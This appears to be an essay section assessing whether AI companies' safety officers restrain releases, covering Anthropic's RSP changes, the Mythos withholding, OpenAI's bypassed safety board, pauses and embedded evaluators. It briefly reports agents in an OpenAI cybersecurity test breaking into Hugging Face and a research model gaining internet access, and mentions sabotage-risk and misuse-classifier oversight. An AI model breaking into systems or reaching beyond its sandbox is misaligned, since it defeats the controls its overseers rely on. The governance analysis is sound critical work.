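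Sam McCandlish was the responsible scaling officer (RSO) for most of that period, and Jared Kaplan took over in the month of the disclosure. In its account, Anthropic doesn't identify who found the lapses. It also isn't publicly known whether McCandlish included them in his quarterly reports to the board.

One lesson Anthropic drew was that it had to track its own compliance better. The yearly outside review of its procedures should help. However, Anthropic doesn't seem to have published the results of any review, so outsiders can't tell whether a reviewer has found further lapses or whether the officer corrected them.

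### Stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4

The best evidence that the officer's policy changed what Anthropic did comes from May 2025. The RSP required stricter safeguards, called ASL-3, for any model that could significantly help people with basic scientific training make biological weapons. These included better protection against theft of the model and classifiers, which are separate AI systems that block dangerous requests and answers. Anthropic couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 had this ability, so it activated the safeguards when it launched the model on May 22.

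Anthropic later counted this as a success for the policy. It had hoped the RSP would force it to treat safeguards as launch requirements, and it credits the ASL-3 standard with pushing it to build increasingly accurate classifiers. The company is judging itself, but the claim is plausible because the policy set out the work well before the model that needed it existed.

The policy required the officer's approval for the launch, and Kaplan explained the danger to TIME magazine. It isn't known whether he had to argue for the safeguards or whether the launch waited for them. Anthropic describes the cost of the safeguards as reasonable, so the decision probably didn't severely test anyone's willingness to give up revenue.

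Eight days before the launch, Anthropic had also narrowed the standard. Until then, the only insiders the policy explicitly said ASL-3 security did not have to stop were highly sophisticated ones working for a hostile state. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic calls this a minor revision. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* quotes the rules in force since 2024, under which the CEO and the responsible scaling officer propose such changes, so Kaplan would have taken part in relaxing a standard he was about to apply.

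Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* raised a different complaint about the launch. In 2023 Anthropic had promised to define its next safety level, ASL-4, before it trained a model that needed ASL-3, but it had since changed that promise. The policy's version history didn't highlight the change, although a marked-up copy linked from the same page showed it. A good compliance officer would have wanted the change in the summary.

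### The officer and the February 2026 rewrite

Williams and Freund report that Holden Karnofsky, a member of Anthropic's staff, led the February 2026 rewrite that dropped the commitment to pause. Kaplan, the last known RSO, would have had to propose the rewrite jointly with the CEO, and he defended it in an interview with TIME. He argued that Anthropic wouldn't help anyone by stopping training models while its competitors raced ahead.

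Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite. Tests often couldn't settle whether a model had crossed one of the policy's thresholds. The political climate had turned against regulation, so governments were unlikely to impose the same limits on everyone. And a single company might be unable to put in place the safeguards planned for later models. Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* links the timing to a Pentagon pressure campaign, but no public evidence shows that the campaign caused the change.

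Anthropic's responsible scaling officer took part in raising a capability threshold while finding it hard to say that a model was below it. On February 10, Anthropic determined that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, didn't cross the threshold for automating AI research, but added that confidently ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult. Crossing the threshold would have obliged the company to make a full case that it had dealt with the most immediate risks of a model pursuing its own goals. Two weeks later, the new policy replaced the threshold with a higher one and dropped that obligation. Anthropic didn't abandon the subject, since it had already chosen to publish reports on the risk of sabotage by its strongest models.

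This is the most serious criticism of Kaplan's record as RSO. If the person responsible for enforcing a rule also sponsors its repeal, nobody in the procedure has the job of defending the rule. The board approved the change and the trustees had a right to be consulted, but both would normally rely on the officer to explain what the company was giving up.

Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, replies that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. He concedes that readers could easily get the impression that the company had bound itself. One commenter on the piece says Anthropic employees encouraged that impression by telling him that the RSP was an explicit commitment he should hold the company to.

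A better defense of the officer is that the old rule gave him a bad incentive. Williams and Freund explain that declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause, so Anthropic had a reason not to declare it. An officer in that position will be tempted to find that the model is just under the threshold. Without the threat of a pause, he can report a danger more candidly, though he also has less power to act on it. Chris Painter of METR, quoted by Engadget, liked the new emphasis on open reporting but feared a "frog-boiling" effect, in which the company gradually gets used to danger.

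An officer can reasonably say that a rule no longer works, as a CCO would about an unworkable section of a code of conduct. But Kaplan's other roles at Anthropic gave him reasons to want the company to keep building. Nothing public shows whether he resisted any part of the rewrite, or whether the directors or trustees asked for changes before they accepted it.

### A model held back outside the policy

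On February 24, the day the new policy took effect, Anthropic began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview inside the company. Before that, it held a 24-hour review of whether the model might damage its internal systems, its first such review. Tests later showed that the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. In April, Anthropic decided to give the model only to selected organizations, for defensive work.

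This is the best-known case of Anthropic withholding a model, and holding back a finished product was costly. But Anthropic writes in the model's system card, a report on its abilities and risks, that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". The RSP doesn't list hacking among its main dangers. The RSO did help assess the model, since he had the final word on how it affected the company's last Risk Report. His formal finding was that catastrophic risks remained low, which gave no reason to withhold the model.

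He may still have argued for the limited release, since a chief science officer would surely have been part of the discussion. If so, he did it without using his powers as responsible scaling officer.

The launch also led to a public accusation that Anthropic had broken its policy. On April 7, Anthropic published the risk analysis that the RSP requires for a significantly more capable public model, but some partners had already been using the model for weeks. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos*, a post on an online forum, argues that this timing breached the policy on most plausible readings. Anthropic could answer that early access for a few partners isn't public deployment, a term the policy didn't define.

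It is less clear whether Anthropic met a second deadline. It had 30 days to publish a discussion of any model used internally that posed significant risks beyond those of its public models. It published 42 days after internal use began, but the 30 days started only when Anthropic "determined" that the model met that description, and the policy set no deadline for that determination.

The post acknowledges that these are small matters and treats them mainly as a sign of whether Anthropic can follow a checklist. A compliance officer's job is to make sure a company does. Because the RSO interprets the policy, he was the natural person to decide both questions in advance and record his reasons. It isn't known whether he did. In May 2026 Anthropic refined its rules on such updates.

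### The delays of November 2026

Dario Amodei announced three delays on November 30. He wrote that Anthropic had paused general releases of new frontier models because it found its misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026). It had also limited employees' use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring, and had postponed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. CyberScoop applies the six weeks in its headline to the model's release, but ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that they apply to pretraining. Amodei said the delay would grow if he wasn't satisfied with progress by January.

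Six weeks is short by the standards of most industries, but Amodei called it substantial because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also moved staff to safety and security work, providing resources on a scale that few compliance officers ever get. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had already transferred dozens of technical employees and was transferring more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models.

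Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the training delay. But Anthropic was under a lot of pressure. Its shares had begun trading 11 days earlier, the same day more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters. Several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company in the preceding months, and a coalition had just declared that Anthropic wasn't a safe AI developer. Amodei had also argued publicly for a slower pace since September, and it would have been awkward for him to keep asking that of the industry while changing nothing himself.

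The company's shares closed 15.9% higher that day, ABC News reports. Rumors of an Anthropic breakthrough in breaking encryption had spread over the weekend and may have moved the price too, so the rise doesn't show that markets reward delay. But it gives safety officers a counterexample to the claim that shareholders will never tolerate a delay.

The RSO's role in the decision is unknown. Since April the policy has stated that Anthropic remains free to pause even when the policy doesn't require it, so the CEO didn't need to invoke any rule. But somebody must have tested the classifiers and reported that they fell short, and the RSO has to approve relevant releases, so it would be surprising if the officer wasn't involved. The public nevertheless learned of it as the CEO's own decision, from an essay on his personal website.

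*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes Anthropic's recent measures as first steps that the company hopes to formalize over time. One is a trial rule under which the company won't use a new frontier model to improve later models for the first 14 days after training it. Amodei wants lawmakers to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds 14 days hopelessly inadequate. If six more generations of models led to dangerously capable AI, the rule would add only 12 weeks in total. A fixed waiting period is still useful to the officer, though, because anyone can check it against a calendar. The rule would be much more useful in the RSP than in an essay, because the CEO can end a trial without asking the board.

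### OpenAI's bypassed board and departing safety staff

OpenAI's record includes more open conflict. In its early years of selling products, OpenAI and its main investor, Microsoft, shared a Deployment Safety Board to approve releases of OpenAI's strongest models. Kevin Roose reported in *The New York Times* in June 2024 that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India in late 2022 without waiting for the board's approval. His source was Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. Microsoft first denied the account and later confirmed it.

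Keach Hagey's biography of Sam Altman, *The Optimist* (2025), adds that Altman, OpenAI's CEO, told the company's directors that the safety board had approved three new features of GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for the paperwork and found that the safety board had approved only one. The directors learned about the test in India from an employee who stopped one of them in a hallway.

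In both cases, people bypassed an existing approval process. No safety officer is known to have objected, and it seems nobody was responsible for telling the directors when a release skipped its review. A CCO with direct access to the board could have told them within a day.

Jan Leike co-led OpenAI's team studying how to control AI systems much smarter than people until he resigned in May 2024. He wasn't a compliance officer either. OpenAI had promised his team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by mid-2023. When he left, Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Withholding resources is probably the easiest way to weaken a monitor, because no one has to refuse anything outright. OpenAI broke up the team after he left. His resignation made the dispute public, but he had no authority over releases,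 and no launch is known to have changed because of it. He joined Anthropic the same month.

Time for testing also ran short. *The Washington Post* reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had cut its safety tests of GPT-4o to one week to meet a launch date. By April 2025, according to a *Financial Times* report cited by Obsolete, the time for safety testing had fallen from months to days. Automated tests can explain some of the reduction, but a tester with a few days has little chance to investigate a strange result.

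The head of preparedness, the OpenAI post most like the RSO's, has changed hands often. Aleksander Madry took it in October 2023 and moved to research on reasoning in July 2024. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela followed him and moved to other work in 2025. Dylan Scandinaro then held the job for five months. All three moved to other jobs inside the company, and none is known to have left the post over a disagreement. Prosecutors would still ask a company about turnover like that in its compliance department. An officer who stays for five months can hardly build the relationships that lead people to report bad news.

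OpenAI paused some model training twice in 2026, while that post was apparently empty. In July, agents in one of its cybersecurity tests broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios reported that on August 18 OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn by trial and error. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes a second pause, from September 20 to October 1, in the training and testing of its most capable models, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It isn't clear who ordered either pause or whether the Safety Advisory Group recommended it. Both pauses were serious interruptions, but they began only after OpenAI's safeguards had failed.

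### Did the officers matter?

The table covers only the occasions when a company, or someone with authority over it, held a model back or asked for a delay.

| Decision | What came before it | Who acted, as far as is known | Safety officer's known part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic activates stronger safeguards, May 2025 | Its own tests, under a rule it had already written | Anthropic, with the RSO's required approval | Kaplan explained the danger in public |
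| Anthropic limits Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Tests that showed its hacking ability | Anthropic, outside the RSP | RSO judged that catastrophic risks stayed low |
| OpenAI pauses some training, August 2026 | The break-in at Hugging Face | OpenAI | None known |
| OpenAI pauses training and tests, September 2026 | A model's access to the internet | OpenAI | None known |
| Anthropic delays releases and training, November 2026 | Weak classifiers, protests, resignations | The CEO announced it | None known |
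| OpenAI's safety committee asks for two delays | Not public | Zico Kolter, the committee's chair | None known; Kolter is a director |

On one reading, CEOs, accidents and outsiders produced this restraint, and the officers mostly processed the paperwork. This reading explains the timing well, since OpenAI stopped twice after its own systems had misbehaved and Anthropic slowed down when its critics were loudest. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes a list that Amodei drew up in October to answer a critic. The list covers costly safety measures, including the delay of Mythos and aggressive filtering of biological content. Mowshowitz accepts that these were expensive but thinks that in several cases other considerations forced Anthropic to take them.

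The other reading is that officers do most of their work out of public view. Kolter's requests support this, because the public knows about them only from his testimony. An officer who persuades a CEO in private will usually let the CEO take the credit. But the public would also hear nothing if the officer did nothing, so this reading needs some positive evidence.

There is a little evidence that AI safety officers have influence in practice. Anthropic's safeguards of May 2025 followed from a written rule that an officer administered, and they came before any known disaster, as they should in a working compliance program. But the rule was then backed by the threat of a pause, which Anthropic dropped nine months later, so the example is weaker evidence about the officer's influence today.

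On balance, the first reading better explains when companies stopped, while the second may help explain why Anthropic had tests and standards for judging whether to stop. Neither reading establishes that an AI safety officer can restrain an unwilling CEO. The officer and the CEO are not known to have disagreed in any of these cases. The cases are much more like Goldman Sachs' retreat from mortgages in 2006, when the finance chief supported the control staff, than Michael Roseman's dispute with Jon Corzine at MF Global.

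One would expect an officer who co-founded the company and shares the CEO's view of its mission to agree with the CEO. Their agreement could mean that both are careful, or that the officer no longer notices what an outsider would object to. It will become clear which is true only when the CEO badly wants to release something despite evidence that it is dangerous.

### What embedded evaluators can see

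Outside evaluators have been working inside both Anthropic and OpenAI since the autumn of 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*, published in October, describes giving six METR staff access like that of employees, and compares them to the examiners regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. CyberScoop also lists SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. Both have less access and weaker rights to publish. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each covering an agreed scope. These evaluators publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

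After studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, METR estimated that the company was improving its models' abilities at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, ABC News reports. METR believed that much of the increase came from the help of AI itself. Outsiders without this access couldn't have worked that out from published test scores.

Evaluators could use the same methods to check whether the responsible scaling officer (RSO) approved a release before it happened, and whether the evidence the RSO saw matched what the testers had found. They could also ask the testers whether anyone had told them to stop looking. If the company replaced an RSO a week after a difficult meeting, evaluators working in the same building would probably hear about it. A CEO who knew this might hesitate to overrule the RSO without a good reason.

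Evaluators would still miss some things. A CEO and an officer who have worked together for years can settle a disagreement over dinner and leave no record. Evaluators also can't observe the proposals that managers dropped because they expected a refusal, or correct for a bias that the officer shares with everyone else involved. And an officer might become less careful because they expect METR to catch any problems, much as Pernell and her coauthors suspect that bank managers became less careful once their banks had a chief risk officer.

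The evaluators' independence has limits too. Bank examiners work for a regulator that can demand records and impose penalties, while METR is at Anthropic by invitation. Accenture sells services built on Claude, so it has the kind of conflict that biased the auditors in Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman's experiment. A company could also have an evaluator assess the model's abilities but not the decision to release it. The evaluator could then report that a model was dangerous without learning that the safety officer had tried to stop its release.

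It would help if the evaluators also published, once a year, how many releases the safety officer reviewed, how many the officer refused or delayed, and how often someone overruled the officer. These totals would reveal few commercial secrets. Several years without a refusal, at a company whose models kept causing incidents, would be hard to explain unless the officer was weak, though a single year without one wouldn't prove it.
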